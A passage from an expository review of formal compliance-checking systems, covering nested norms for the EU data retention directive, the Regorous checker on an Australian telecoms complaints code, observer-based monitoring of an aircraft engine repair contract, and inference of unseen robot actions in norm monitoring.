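| Prohibition | Violated | Discharged | Discharged |

The deadlines `now` and `never` are special cases. An obligation with the deadline `now` must be fulfilled immediately, and a prohibition with the deadline `never` is permanent.

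The deadline is an event in the trace, so an obligation stays open until that event arrives. This avoids the premature verdicts of the university axioms, provided that something records the end of the month in the trace. By default, either verdict removes the norm. A provider that misses the deadline therefore no longer owes Charles the data unless another rule creates a new duty, and a permanent ban lasts only until its first violation. For this reason, the Charter's institution in the case study reimposes its bans after each breach.

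### Norms about norms

The directive tells governments what to require of companies. King and colleagues represent this by putting one obligation inside another:

```
obl( obl(storeData(isp, ada, metadata), now), now )
```

The inner obligation requires the provider to store Ada's metadata, and the outer one requires the UK to have the inner obligation in force. The program can check the outer obligation because it treats obligations as entries in the record, where it can look for them as it would for any other fact. King and colleagues also considered writing norms as evaluations, such as "storing metadata is good", but found this more complicated because checking a norm about another norm would then mean comparing the rules themselves.

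To check a lower institution, the program copies that institution's current obligations and prohibitions into the record of the institution above it and translates them into the higher institution's terms. Obligations are simple to translate. If storing metadata counts as storing personal data, then an obligation to store metadata counts as an obligation to store personal data.

The program derives a general prohibition only if the lower institution forbids every act that counts as the more general act. A ban on storing metadata, for example, does not amount to a ban on storing personal data, because a provider could still store the content of messages. In the case study, the UK regulations separately forbid storing Ada's email bodies, email subjects, text messages and voice recordings, and together these amount to a ban on storing content. When Ada consents to the storage of her voice recordings,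 the ban on storing them lapses, and so does the general ban on storing content.

King and colleagues themselves raise a philosophical objection to translating obligations like this. Someone may believe that King Arthur slew Sir Lancelot without believing that he slew a person who never existed, even if Lancelot never existed. Substitution may fail for obligations in the same way. A legislator who requires companies to store metadata, but does not regard it as personal, has arguably not required anyone to store personal data. King and colleagues set the problem aside by assuming that whoever includes a counts-as rule in an institution also accepts it inside obligations. This is reasonable for a court reviewing legislation, since the court's reading is the one that matters.

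### One rule through three levels

Suppose Ada uses the provider's service without having consented to the storage of her data. The UK regulations now oblige the provider to store her metadata, and the directive obliges the UK to impose exactly that obligation. The UK has therefore complied with the directive. In the Charter's institution, the program continues as follows:

1. It copies in the directive's obligation to oblige the storage of Ada's metadata.
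2. Storing metadata counts as storing personal data, so this becomes an obligation to oblige the storage of personal data.
3. Ada has not consented, so it becomes an obligation to oblige non-consensual processing.
4. Obliging non-consensual processing counts as unfair processing, so it becomes an obligation to process data unfairly.
5. An obligation to process data unfairly counts as unfair processing.
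6. The Charter permanently prohibits unfair processing, so the program records a violation.

The fifth step looks odd, because requiring something is not usually the same as doing it. King and colleagues need it because their version of the Charter forbids unfair processing but contains no separate ban on laws that require it. As a result, the violation follows from the obligation alone, even if the provider never stores a byte. If the provider does store the metadata, it discharges its own duty under UK law. (One printed code sample has the rule behind the fourth step back to front, so that unfair processing produces the obligation. The formal definition has it the right way round.)

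If Ada signs a consent form, the third step fails and the chain stops there. King and colleagues included this in their run of 17 events, in which Ada uses the service once before consenting and once after. The first use leads to violations of four Charter prohibitions:

| Charter prohibition | Why the directive violates it | After Ada consents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair processing | It requires storage without consent | No violation |
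| Disrespect for privacy | It requires storage of personal data | Violation |
| Leaving data unprotected | It requires storage even without anonymisation | Violation |
| No control by an independent authority | It requires storage with no ban on keeping the data outside the EU | Violation |

The last violation no longer arises at the end of the run, because a data regulator has banned storage outside the EU. The UK regulations comply with the directive throughout. They forbid deleting the metadata before 12 months and require deletion by 13, which fits the directive's range of 6 to 24 months. The directive also requires data to be handed to the authorities without undue delay, and the encoding treats the UK's one-month limit as meeting this requirement.

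The program agrees with the court that the directive conflicted with the Charter, but this was almost guaranteed, because King and colleagues wrote the Charter's counts-as rules after the ruling and built their reading of it into them. They read the court as holding that storing metadata was storing personal data, and that storing personal data without consent was unfair processing. Given those two premises and the fifth step, the program only has to connect them. It does this correctly and also shows which violations depend on consent, but this is not evidence that it could have predicted the judgment. A harder test would be to apply the same Charter rules, unchanged, to another directive on which the court has ruled. I expect the program would have trouble with cases that require balancing interests, because a counts-as rule either applies or does not, and cannot weigh a loss of privacy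 against the value of the data to an investigation.

King and colleagues wrote the program in answer set programming, a style of logic programming in which a solver looks for every set of facts that satisfies the rules. A drafter can leave some events open and ask for any run, up to a given length, in which a lower institution violates a higher one. If the solver finds none, the design passes for all runs up to that length. The number of sequences to consider rises steeply with the number of open places, and reaches 3.2 million with 20 possible events and five open places. Nesting norms inside norms also makes the program grow exponentially.

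King and colleagues prove that the program's answers match their formal definitions exactly. The proof does not address whether the encoded rules match the law.

### A telecoms code in 176 rules

Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code took effect in September 2012, and from April 2013 companies had to attest each year that they complied with it. In May and June 2012, Governatori tested Regorous on the code's section on complaints, working with a company that would soon have to follow the code.

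Regorous needs a diagram of the procedure, in which someone has annotated each task with its effects, such as "complaint acknowledged". It also needs the regulation, written as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, this obligation arises". The software generates the possible paths through the diagram and checks the obligations after every task on each path, as it would during a live run. It then reports the paths, tasks and rules behind each problem.

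One clause of the code shows how much an encoder has to decide. A supplier must acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer makes it in person or by phone, and within two working days if it comes by email. The immediate duty applies at a single moment, while the email duty stays open until its deadline. A supplier cannot fulfil the duty in advance, because it cannot acknowledge a complaint before receiving it. Governatori also reads the clause as creating a duty that outlasts its deadline, so a late supplier still owes the customer an acknowledgement. Another clause forbids suppliers to take credit management action over a disputed sum while the complaint is under investigation, and this ban applies at every step.

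The section has about 100 clauses and uses about 120 defined terms. Governatori's team translated it by hand into 176 rules, 33 of which only define terms used in the others. Seven priority statements determine which rule applies when two conflict. Most of the duties are achievement obligations, with 90 distinct ones compared to 11 maintenance obligations.

The company had no formal diagrams of its procedures, so the team drew them with staff who knew the code but had never used process-modelling software. Regorous found that the existing procedures broke the new code in "several areas". The company already knew about some of these, and its business analysts accepted others that were new to them as genuine. The team then corrected the procedures and added new ones that the code required, which brought the total to six diagrams. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance*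 (2024), a systematic review, also counts six processes.

Five of the diagrams were small enough to check in seconds. The largest, with 41 tasks and 12 decision points, took about 40 seconds on a laptop. Governatori notes in *A Short Introduction to the Regorous Compliance by Design Methodology* that deciding whether every path complies is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Later pilots in banking, insurance and construction suggested that this limit seldom matters in practice.

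The evaluation is less informative about accuracy and effort. Governatori doesn't report the number of breaches, false alarms or missed problems, or the hours spent on encoding. The trial lasted two months, so the encoding took roughly that long at most, but this doesn't show how many people worked on it. The strongest evidence for Regorous is that it found real problems that the company's own analysts had missed.

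### Breach and remedy

Many regulations say what should happen after a breach. Governatori calls a violation compensated if the offender then fulfils every duty that the rules impose as a remedy. Regorous represents this with a chain, as in this rule about a restaurant licensed to sell alcohol:

```
restaurant, [P] sell_alcohol  ⇒  [OM] show_license ⊗ [OAPNP] pay_fine
```

The restaurant must display its licence at all times, and if it fails to, it must pay a fine. The symbol ⊗ joins a duty to its remedy. A chain can include a further remedy for failing to pay the fine, and carrying out a later remedy makes up for the earlier breaches.

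Suppose the licence is missing from the wall on Tuesday. A checker that asks only whether the restaurant broke a rule gives the same answer whether or not it pays. A checker that recognises remedies separates the two cases:

| Licence | Fine | Strong compliance: no violations | Weak compliance: no uncompensated violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always displayed | None due | Yes | Yes |
| Missing on Tuesday | Paid | No | Yes |
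| Missing on Tuesday | Unpaid | No | No |

Regorous accepts a path with compensated violations as compliant. The missing licence is still a violation, because a rule in force imposed a duty that was not met, and a regulator counting breaches should count it. The remedy changes only the verdict on the path as a whole. The term "weakly compliant" can also confuse readers of the evaluation, because Governatori uses it both for a path whose violations all have remedies and for a procedure with at least one compliant path.

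The restaurant rule also shows how easily an encoding can go wrong. Governatori explains that the restaurant cannot pay the fine before the breach, but the rule labels the payment `OAPNP`, which the paper's key defines as a duty that early performance can satisfy. Read literally, the rule would let a restaurant pay once in advance and then take down its licence.

Compensation is also different from permission. Governatori (2014) demonstrates this in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* with an invented privacy act. The act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but excuses a collector who destroys the information before looking at it. It also forbids collecting medical information, except by those with permission to collect personal information. A company with no court order collects both kinds, then destroys the personal information unread. This compensates for the first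 breach, but doesn't give the company permission to collect personal information. The ban on collecting medical information therefore still applied to it. The act provides no remedy for that second breach, so the company has not complied.

Governatori uses the example to argue against writing norms in temporal logic, which describes sequences of states with operators such as "always" and "eventually". In the translation he examines, "collection is permitted" becomes "collection happens at some point". An illegal collection then makes the permission true, and the formula for medical information goes wrong as well. *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* (2016) replies that standard temporal logic can describe the acceptable sequences exactly: a destruction follows every illegal collection of personal information, and nobody illegally collects medical information. This answers the claim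 that such norms are inexpressible, but whoever writes the formula must first work out which sequences are acceptable, whereas Regorous derives this from the separate rules.

Both versions have a gap that neither side discusses. Suppose the company illegally collects one file on Monday and another on Tuesday, then destroys only Monday's file on Friday. Both formulas accept this run because a destruction follows each collection, and the formulas don't specify which file must be destroyed. A separate normative token for each file, with its own remedy, would reveal that Tuesday's file still exists.

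### A possible breach and an actual one

Checking a design can establish that some possible run breaks a rule, but not that anyone has broken it. Suppose the telecoms company's diagram has a branch on which a clerk closes an emailed complaint without acknowledging it. Regorous will report the branch, and the company should remove it, but perhaps no clerk has ever taken it, so there may be no neglected customer and nobody to fine. Ada's case is also hypothetical, because she is a character in a test.

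Even a procedure that passes the check may break rules in practice. Governatori argues that if software runs the procedure and follows the diagram faithfully, every real case will comply, and the company may not need to monitor them. But when people carry out the tasks and can vary them, a compliant diagram shows only how the work should be done, and the company needs other methods to find out what they did. The telecoms trial was closer to the case where people do the work, since its diagrams came from experts' descriptions of their work. Regorous also follows each loop only once, so it could miss a rule that a procedure breaks only on the third repetition.

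Hulstijn argues in *Evidence-based compliance engineering* that laws usually concern cases, such as customers, transactions or buildings, and that a procedure is only a means of handling them properly. An organisation complies if it can demonstrate that the requirements hold for all its cases, and checking a diagram produces no documents to show an inspector. Hulstijn proposes linking each case in a database to the legal requirements and to the evidence that it meets them, and checking again whenever a case or a law changes. This would come much closer to detecting actual violations, but so far the proposal is a sketch with two illustrative scenarios.

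### Whose reading of the law?

Both programs apply rules that someone has already interpreted. Hulstijn objects that this leaves out the hardest part of compliance. Legislators often choose vague words so that a law will still apply when technology changes. EU data protection law requires "appropriate" security, and what is appropriate depends on the data and the purpose. Hulstijn also discusses banks' duty to report unusual transactions. Among companies that failed to report them, mistakes in interpreting the rules and mapping them onto the company's systems appear to have mattered more than mistakes in carrying out the procedures. A checker that starts from a finished encoding would repeat any mistake in interpretation in every verdict.

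Some passages of the Australian code are easier to check automatically than others. The code requires suppliers to demonstrate fairness and courtesy, but it lists specific actions that do so, including prompt acknowledgement, and a program can test for those. Elsewhere it requires suppliers to resolve complaints in a fair manner. To check that, someone must first judge whether the resolution is fair and annotate a task in the diagram with "resolved fairly", which Regorous then takes as true.

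Hulstijn proposes keeping a separate formal version for each interpretation, such as a strict one and a lenient one, and comparing the results. The program of King and colleagues suits this approach because its interpretations are separate rules that a user can replace. For example, without the rule that storing metadata counts as storing personal data, the chain to unfair processing stops at the second step, and the program no longer reports that violation. Two lawyers who disagree about the directive could see that their dispute depends on this one rule.

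This makes the choice of reading visible, but the number of versions can grow quickly. Ten disputed terms with two readings each give 1,024 combinations. If every version gives the same verdict, the dispute over wording does not matter for that case. If the verdicts differ, the system should report which reading each one depends on, such as a violation on the strict reading and none on the lenient one. A court or regulator then has to choose between the readings.

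Even an agreed interpretation of a regulation becomes outdated when the regulation changes. According to *How telcos must handle complaints*, guidance from Australia's telecoms regulator, ACMA, the complaint rules are now in an industry standard from 2018, with newer rules for complaints about network outages. A company using Regorous today would have to encode the current text and keep the 176 rules from 2012 for any older complaints still in dispute.

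## An aerospace repair contract: monitors and trusted observers

Regorous uses its analysts' descriptions of each task without checking them. A monitor of real dealings between companies also depends on other people's reports, and a party to the contract may profit from a false report. *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms* (Modgil, Oren and colleagues, 2015) presents a framework designed to address this problem and applies it to a contract for repairing aircraft engines.

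*Case Studies for Contract-based Systems* (Jakob, Pěchouček and colleagues, 2008) describes the business behind the contract. Airlines increasingly buy working engines as a service. The engine maker earns money for every hour its engines are available, and may have to pay a penalty if a plane is grounded waiting for one. These contracts are worth millions of euros and can last several years.

A sample contract in *Electronic Business Contracts between Services*, by Miles, Oren and colleagues, obliges the engine maker to service at least 90% of engines within the airline's preferred time. It also restricts where parts come from. For example, an airline may accept parts that either of two competitors has used, but not parts from a third. The maker subcontracts repairs to service sites at airports, and these sites buy parts from suppliers. One late part can therefore put the service site in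 breach of its contract with the maker, and the maker in breach of its contract with the airline.

### Five parts and five states

Modgil and colleagues divide every norm into five parts. The service site in their test, called Heathhedge, has this duty to repair engines:

| Part | Question it answers | Repair duty |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Obligation or permission? | Obligation |
| Activation | What triggers it? | Heathhedge receives a repair order at time T |
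| Condition | What must be true? | Heathhedge has repaired the engine, or the seven days are not yet over |
| Expiration | What ends it? | Heathhedge has repaired the engine, or the seven days are over |
| Target | Who has to comply? | Heathhedge |

The framework has no separate type for bans. The contract forbids Heathhedge to buy parts from a manufacturer called Cmans, and the framework represents this as an obligation not to order from Cmans.

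Because the condition includes a time limit, it avoids the premature verdicts that the university axioms produce. An engine still in pieces on day three satisfies the condition because the seven days are not over.

The monitor turns each norm into a transition network, a diagram of five states connected by arrows called arcs. Each arc's label specifies what must be true before the monitor can follow that arc.

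| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Activated | The activation holds |
| Activated | Not violated | The condition holds |
| Activated | Violated | The condition fails |
| Not violated | Violated | The condition fails |
| Violated | Not violated | The condition holds |
| Violated or not violated | Expired | The expiration holds |

The abstract network is a template. Each time a repair order arrives, the monitor makes a copy of the template, called the normative token, fills in the engine and the time, and moves the token to "activated".

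The two arcs between "violated" and "not violated" handle maintenance obligations, such as Modgil and colleagues' example of the duty to drive on the left. A driver who sets out on the right is in violation, and moving to the left returns the token to "not violated". When the journey ends, the token expires and the monitor reports the duty as fulfilled or violated, depending on the token's last state. Someone who drives on the right for an hour and moves over just before parking therefore gets a final report of "fulfilled". The monitor also reports the violation when it happens, but anyone who reads only the final reports will miss it.

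A norm remains in place after one of its tokens expires. The framework doesn't record when norms are enacted or repealed, although an operator can add or remove networks while the system runs. The monitor keeps templates and tokens in separate sets, so removing a template stops new duties from arising but leaves open ones in place. Miles and colleagues, by contrast, define a contract as terminated when none of its clauses has any force. To terminate a contract in that sense, the operator would also have to delete the open tokens.

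### Why the monitor must check for violations before expiry

A single report can satisfy two arcs. In an example from Modgil and colleagues, a traffic warden finds a car on a yellow line between 2 and 3 pm. The warden must post a penalty notice or call a tow truck before leaving. The duty expires when the warden does either or leaves the scene.

Suppose the warden walks away without doing anything. The token is in "not violated", and the report that the warden has left satisfies both of these arcs:

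- to "violated", because there is no notice, no tow truck and no warden;
- to "expired", because the warden has left.

If the monitor took the arc to "expired" first, it would close the token from "not violated" and wrongly record that the warden had fulfilled the duty. It therefore has to try the arcs between "violated" and "not violated" before that one. The token then moves to "violated" and from there to "expired", and the final report is correct.

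The same thing happens whenever a deadline both breaks the condition and ends the duty. If Heathhedge hasn't repaired the engine by day eight, the passing of the seventh day satisfies both arcs. A monitor that checked them in the wrong order would clear every late repair.

The algorithm that Modgil and colleagues print tries the arcs in the right order but does not stop after the first move. After moving the warden's token to "violated", it keeps checking the arcs out of the token's original state, finds that the one to "expired" also holds, and moves the token again. It notifies the manager, the agent responsible for sanctions, only after this second move. Because the notice depends on the token's final state, the manager learns that the duty has expired but not that the warden violated it. Ending the search after one move would fix this, because the token could then expire when the next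 message arrived. The working prototype reported a late repair as both violated and expired, so it must have differed from the printed version.

In *Monitoring and Explanation of Contract Execution*, Meneguzzi, Modgil and colleagues (2009) detect missed deadlines by sending every network a time message at regular intervals.

### A goods order, day by day

The framework's most detailed example is an order for goods. The supplier tells the buyer that the goods are in stock. Within seven days, either the buyer must cancel, or the buyer must accept and the buyer's finance department must pay. The duty lapses if the supplier goes bankrupt. In slightly shortened form, the encoding is:

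```
Activation:  the supplier notifies the buyer at time T that the goods are in stock
Condition:   cancelled ∨ (accepted ∧ paid) ∨ now < T+7
Expiration:  cancelled ∨ (accepted ∧ paid) ∨ now > T+7 ∨ bankrupt
Target:      the buyer and the finance department
```

Suppose the notice arrives on day 0 and the monitor's clock counts whole days. The token is in "not violated" from the start, because fewer than seven days have passed. What happens next depends on the parties:

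| Events | Token | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cancels on day 3 | Expires on day 3 | Fulfilled |
| Buyer accepts on day 2, finance pays on day 5 | Expires on day 5 | Fulfilled |
| Supplier goes bankrupt on day 4 | Expires on day 4 | Fulfilled |
| Buyer accepts on day 2, finance never pays | Violated on day 7, expires on day 8 | Violated |

The report for the bankruptcy is wrong, because nobody cancelled or paid, but the token expires from "not violated", which the monitor counts as fulfilment. Modgil and colleagues had a good reason to put bankruptcy in the expiration. If it were in the activation, a supplier that failed on day 4 would leave the buyer with a duty that had already begun. The error doesn't harm the buyer, since no sanction follows. It matters more if someone uses the reports to rate how reliably companies pay, one of the uses Jakob and colleagues list. Miles and colleagues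 have a separate state, "cancelled", for an obligation that no longer binds anyone, and the network would need something similar.

In the last row, the monitor can also indicate who was at fault. To label the arcs into "violated", it negates the condition and splits the result into alternatives:

```
(¬cancelled ∧ ¬accepted ∧ time is up)  ∨  (¬cancelled ∧ ¬paid ∧ time is up)
```

Each alternative becomes one arc, and the monitor explains a violation with the label of the arc it follows. If the buyer accepted but finance did not pay, only the arc with "¬paid" is open, so the explanation points to the finance department. If neither acted, both arcs are open, and the monitor reports whichever it tries first. A manager who used that explanation to decide which department to fine would be choosing arbitrarily.

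#### Exactly seven days

The condition requires *less than* seven days and the expiration requires *more than* seven, so neither is true on day 7. If the order is still open then, the condition fails and the token moves to "violated", but it cannot expire until day 8. In ordinary English, paying on the seventh day counts as paying within seven days.

Suppose the monitor checks the order on the morning of day 7 and reports a violation, and the finance department pays that afternoon. The payment satisfies the condition, so the token returns to "not violated" and then expires as fulfilled. The manager has received a report of a violation and, a few hours later, a report that the same duty was fulfilled. Modgil and colleagues state that an achievement obligation logically cannot return from "violated" to "not violated", but their encoding makes an exception for this one day. (With a clock that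 counts seconds, the exception would last one second.)

They encode a seven-day limit four times, in three different ways:

| Encoding | Condition allows | Expires after | Open order on day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods order, in words | Less than 7 days | More than 7 days | Violated, not expired |
| Goods order, in logic | At most 7 days | More than 7 days | Not violated |
| Repair order, in words | Less than 7 days | 7 days or more | Violated and expired |
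| Repair order, as a network | At most 7 days | More than 7 days | Not violated |

The versions that allow "at most 7 days" match the contract best, and the prototype used one of them for repairs. But for the goods order, the version written in logic omits the bankruptcy clause. A buyer whose supplier went bankrupt on day 4 would be in violation on day 8 for not paying the supplier.

The aftercare contract has the same kind of gap. Miles and colleagues count the 90% target as met if less than 10% of repairs were late, and as missed if more than 10% were. An engine maker with exactly 10 late repairs out of 100 has met the target, but fits neither definition. Anyone encoding a limit should test the case that falls exactly on it.

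### Agreeing on what counts and who reports it

So far, the monitor has simply known whether the finance department paid. Modgil and colleagues describe two ways to abuse a badly chosen source for this fact:

- **A concealed payment.** The supplier is the one who reports that money has reached its account. It receives the payment, keeps quiet, and benefits when the finance department incurs a penalty.
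- **A false notice.** The duty counts as fulfilled when the finance department sends the supplier a message that it has paid. It sends the message, keeps the money and avoids the penalty.

The false notice works because the parties chose the wrong fact to count as payment. If they agree that only money in the supplier's account counts, sending a message achieves nothing. This is a counts-as rule like those in the data-retention program, except that the parties agree on it instead of inferring it from a judgment. The supplier could still conceal a payment, because it reports what its own account receives. To prevent that, the parties also have to agree on a trusted observer, such as the bank.

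The framework therefore requires both agreements before monitoring starts and builds them into the network. Each condition on an arc specifies a message and the observer that must send it, and the monitor follows the arc only if the message comes from that observer. In the traffic example, a parking attendant reports the car on the yellow line and a calendar reports the time. If the finance department told the monitor that it had paid, the monitor would ignore the message.

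Modgil and colleagues argue that without these requirements, a finance department would refuse to join the system because it might be penalised after paying its bills, and a supplier would refuse because defaulters might never be punished. A record of the agreement also makes sanctions harder to contest in court. But it does not guarantee that the parties have chosen good terms. If two companies sign a contract under which a message counts as payment, the monitor will apply that rule as written.

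The bank's reports also have to arrive. Because the prototype makes the closed-world assumption, it finds an honest finance department in violation on day 8 if the bank's message gets lost, just as it would if the supplier had concealed the payment. Meneguzzi and colleagues assume a completely observable environment, which excludes both lost messages and violations that the monitor cannot see.

### Who watches the observers?

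A bank might make mistakes or side with its larger customer. Modgil and colleagues answer that norms can govern observers too, so that another monitor can check them and a manager can penalise them. In their example, a trader on eBay relies on PayPal, which eBay then owned, to report payments. The trader has more reason to trust those reports if PayPal has a duty to report accurately and faces sanctions for failing to do so.

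This creates the same problem one level up, because someone now has to report on PayPal. Miles and colleagues acknowledge that watching observers by contract "clearly has its limits" and that trust between businesses is needed at some point, which they leave for future work. They also note that the reason for trusting an observer depends on the application. A bank may be a suitable observer for payments, but when one program calls another over a network, there may be no third party, and the combined reports of both sides may be the best available evidence.

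Two alternatives do without a single trusted observer. Modgil and colleagues mention work by Daskalopulu and colleagues in which several fallible observers each report what they believe, and a program works out the most likely state of the contract. This should help with honest mistakes, but not if the supplier has bribed most of the observers. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* describes a scheme that pays participants to catch one another's violations. It avoids disputes by assuming that anyone who finds a violation can supply evidence that takes almost no time to check. That assumption is reasonable for an abusive post, which anybody can reread, but much less so for an unpaid invoice, because a missing payment leaves no evidence to show and only the bank and the supplier can look into the account.

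Today the question comes up most often with smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. In *A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts*, Meloche, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) turn templates of legal contracts into smart contracts that monitor the parties' obligations. The blockchain protects the contract and its record from tampering, but it cannot check whether a report from outside was true when it arrived. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) traces this difficulty to the design of blockchains. An "oracle" here is what Modgil and colleagues call an observer. False reports can be very profitable. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that financial services on blockchains lost more than $400 million to 41 attacks that manipulated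 oracles in 2022.

### What the prototype demonstrated

Modgil and colleagues built a working monitor and connected it to a small simulated supply chain. They wrote the companies, the observer and the monitor as agents in AgentSpeak(L), a programming language for autonomous agents. The contract's three norms were the repair duty, the ban on buying from Cmans, and a permission to buy from another manufacturer, Loylands. Each day of the contract lasted one minute, and the monitor updated its networks every second. All four scenarios began with a repair order at 13:00.

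| Event | Monitor's report |
|---|---|
| Heathhedge sends word of the repair at 13:04 | Repair duty fulfilled and expired |
| No word of the repair by 13:08 | Repair duty violated and expired |
| Heathhedge orders a bearing from Cmans | Ban violated |
| Heathhedge orders a bearing from Loylands | Permission used |

These reports are correct for the norms as encoded. They show that one algorithm can use only the messages between the companies to monitor a permission, a permanent ban and a duty with a deadline.

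The first scenario also contains the false-notice problem. The repair counts as done when Heathhedge sends a message saying so, so Heathhedge could leave the engine unrepaired, send the message on day four and avoid a penalty. Modgil and colleagues point this out and call the choice of encoding "unwise". The observer cannot detect the problem, because it accurately reports that Heathhedge sent the message. A better encoding would rely on an inspector or a test by the engine maker, although the engine maker might then have a reason to fail a good repair. *Bounded Loops* (2026) applies the same principle to AI agents, whose work counts as complete only when a party that the agent cannot reach has judged it complete.

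#### Explaining a late repair

Meneguzzi and colleagues used a similar simulation to find out why violations occur. In one run, the service site orders a part from a permitted supplier that has promised to deliver in time. By day eight there is no repaired engine, and the monitor reports a violation. Using the contract's norms, it can explain only that a repair order arrived, the site ordered a part, and no repair followed. It can't distinguish a careless service site from one whose supplier failed to deliver on time.

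The missing facts are in messages that no norm mentions, such as the supplier's estimate of its delivery date. Meneguzzi and colleagues therefore add more networks for the bidding and delivery steps. These have the form of permissions, so nobody can violate them, and their only purpose is to make the monitor collect the relevant reports. The monitor then links networks that share an observation into a chain leading from the repair order to the late part. The service site is still in violation, but the engine maker now knows where the delay began.

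The monitor receives only the reports that its networks specify, so someone has to add the extra networks before the part goes missing. In a simulation, they can easily be added afterwards and the week run again, but at a real airport the messages might be gone by then.

In another run, one permitted supplier cannot deliver in time, the other has no stock, and the contract forbids the third. The service site obeys the ban and misses its deadline. After reading the explanation, a designer could allow the third supplier when no other can deliver, and the site then repairs the engine on time. The engine maker could find this kind of problem before signing the contract, which is close to the use Jakob and colleagues had in mind. Of the project's four industrial cases, this was the only one intended for a simulator rather than the business itself.

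#### What nobody measured

For the prototype, Modgil and colleagues assumed that the companies trusted the observer and had agreed on which messages counted, the two agreements at the centre of the framework. The observer saw every message, and the researchers did not test what happens when an observer lies, loses a message or reports late. A screen displaying the monitor's reports stood in for a manager, so nobody imposed sanctions. The simulation cannot show whether trusted observers make companies more willing to take part.

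Meneguzzi and colleagues also give no figures for speed or scale. They argue that the work is easy to spread over several computers because the monitor handles each network separately. This is plausible, but a test with three norms and one engine is little evidence of how the monitor would perform for an airline with hundreds of engines. The algorithm as printed would also get slower as it ran. It never deletes old messages, so each time a new message arrived, a single repair order would satisfy the activation condition again and the monitor would create another copy of the same duty.

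Finally, the monitor reports violations only after they have happened, whereas an engine maker would rather hear on day three that Heathhedge is likely to be late. Modgil and colleagues propose adding "danger" states to the network, which a token would enter when, for example, Loylands replied that it could not supply a part. They suggest finding these states by studying what usually happens before a violation, but they had not yet built the feature.

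## Robots observed only part of the time: unseen actions and unknown reasons

The observer in the engine-repair simulation saw every message between the companies. Few institutions can watch that closely. Traffic authorities put speed cameras at a few critical spots, and an office building may have cameras in only some corridors. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, by Natalia Criado and Jose Such, presents a monitor that infers some of the actions it missed and checks those against the norms too.

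The paper's running example has three robots that attend to requests in six offices, *a* to *f*. To prevent collisions, a norm forbids a robot to move into an office that another robot already occupies. Cameras cover only the corridors between *a* and *b*, *b* and *c*, and *b* and *f*.

### Working out what a robot did

The monitor needs a model of everything the robots can do. An action in the model has preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and effects, which hold afterwards. It can also have a concurrent condition, which specifies other actions that must or must not happen at the same time. The example has only one action, shown here in simplified notation:

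```
move(R, X, Y)
    before:  robot R is in office X, and a corridor leads from X to Y
    after:   R is in Y and no longer in X
```

Every robot performs exactly one action per time step. The monitor has each robot's starting position. After that, it labels each fact true, false or unknown instead of making the closed-world assumption.

Robots 1, 2 and 3 start in *a*, *d* and *e*. In the first step, a camera records Robot 1 moving from *a* to *b*, while the other two move out of sight. In the second step, a camera records Robot 3 moving from *a* to *b*. Robot 3 must have been in *a* after the first step, so its unseen action was a move from *e* to *a*. Robot 1 was still in *a* when the first step began, so Robot 3 broke the norm.

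The example also shows a flaw in the norm that Criado and Such do not discuss. The norm depends on where the robots are at the start of a step. Robot 3's second move is therefore also a violation, because Robot 1 was in *b* when the step began, even though it was leaving for *c*. But two robots that enter an empty office at the same moment do not violate the norm, although this is the kind of collision it should prevent.

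### Two robots and a parcel

In general, the monitor lists every combination of actions that the unseen robots could have performed. It discards a combination if the preconditions contradict what it knows about the state before, if the effects contradict what it knows about the state after, or if the actions cannot happen together. Each remaining combination is a possible explanation. If these are *S*₁ to *S*ₖ, the monitor adds to its record only the actions that they all share:

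*R* = *S*₁ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₖ

Suppose two robots, Red and Blue, are in a storeroom with a parcel at 9:00. Moving the parcel to the lab takes both of them, because one has to carry it while the other stays behind to hold the door. Blue has a faulty gripper, so a norm forbids it to carry parcels. At 9:01 a sensor detects the parcel in the lab. The robots have evidently moved it, but no camera recorded which one carried it.

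| Red | Blue | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Carries | Carries | No, because neither holds the door |
| Carries | Holds the door | Yes |
| Holds the door | Carries | Yes, and Blue violates the norm |
| Holds the door | Holds the door | No, because neither carries the parcel |

The two possible explanations have no action in common, so *R* is empty and the monitor cannot tell whether Blue violated the norm. Suppose a camera in the storeroom comes on at 9:01 and shows Red by the door. Red would be in the lab if it had carried the parcel, so only one explanation is left, and the monitor can report that Blue carried the parcel and violated the norm.

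### Knowing the robot but not the action

Robot 2 starts in *d*, where the only corridors lead to *a* and *e*, and there is a robot in each, so it broke the norm whichever way it went. Criado and Such call a violation "identified" if the monitor can determine which action broke the norm, and "discovered" if it can determine only that the agent must have broken one. For a discovered violation, the monitor records one of the possible actions as a stand-in, which in the example is a move to *e*, although Robot 2 went to *a*. An institution that presumes innocence could instead record the action that breaks the least important norm.

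The finding against Robot 2 depends on the model having no action for standing still. If robots could wait, Robot 2 might have stayed in *d*, and the monitor could conclude nothing. Criado and Such point out that when an agent has only forbidden options, the norm may be badly designed, or the agent may have put itself in that position, like a driver who overtakes legally and then has to speed. They leave aside the question of responsibility.

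This scheme can miss a violation even when one certainly occurred. Suppose both robots have faulty grippers and the norm forbids either of them to carry the parcel. Both explanations then contain a violation, so one must have occurred. But each robot could have been the one holding the door, which is allowed, so the monitor cannot establish that Red or Blue in particular broke the norm, and it reports nothing. To catch this, it would have to check whether every explanation contains some violation, and then report that a violation occurred without naming the robot responsible.

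The monitor returns "unknown" when it has too little information. It reports that a robot violated a ban once its information includes a forbidden action, but it reports that the robots kept the ban only if it has information on all their actions. For an obligation, information on the required action is enough to report compliance, but reporting a violation requires information on all the robots' actions. This method works because the monitor can calculate how many actions it missed. For example, if three robots act in every step and the cameras recorded one action, two are missing. The engine-repair monitor had no such count, so it could not distinguish a lost message from an unmet duty.

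### Why the monitor needs a shortcut

Listing every combination quickly becomes impossible. With *n* unseen robots and *k* possible actions for each, there are *k*ⁿ combinations. Red and Blue had four, but twenty robots with six options each have about 3.7 quadrillion. (The worst-case formula in the paper seems to have the base and the exponent the wrong way round.)

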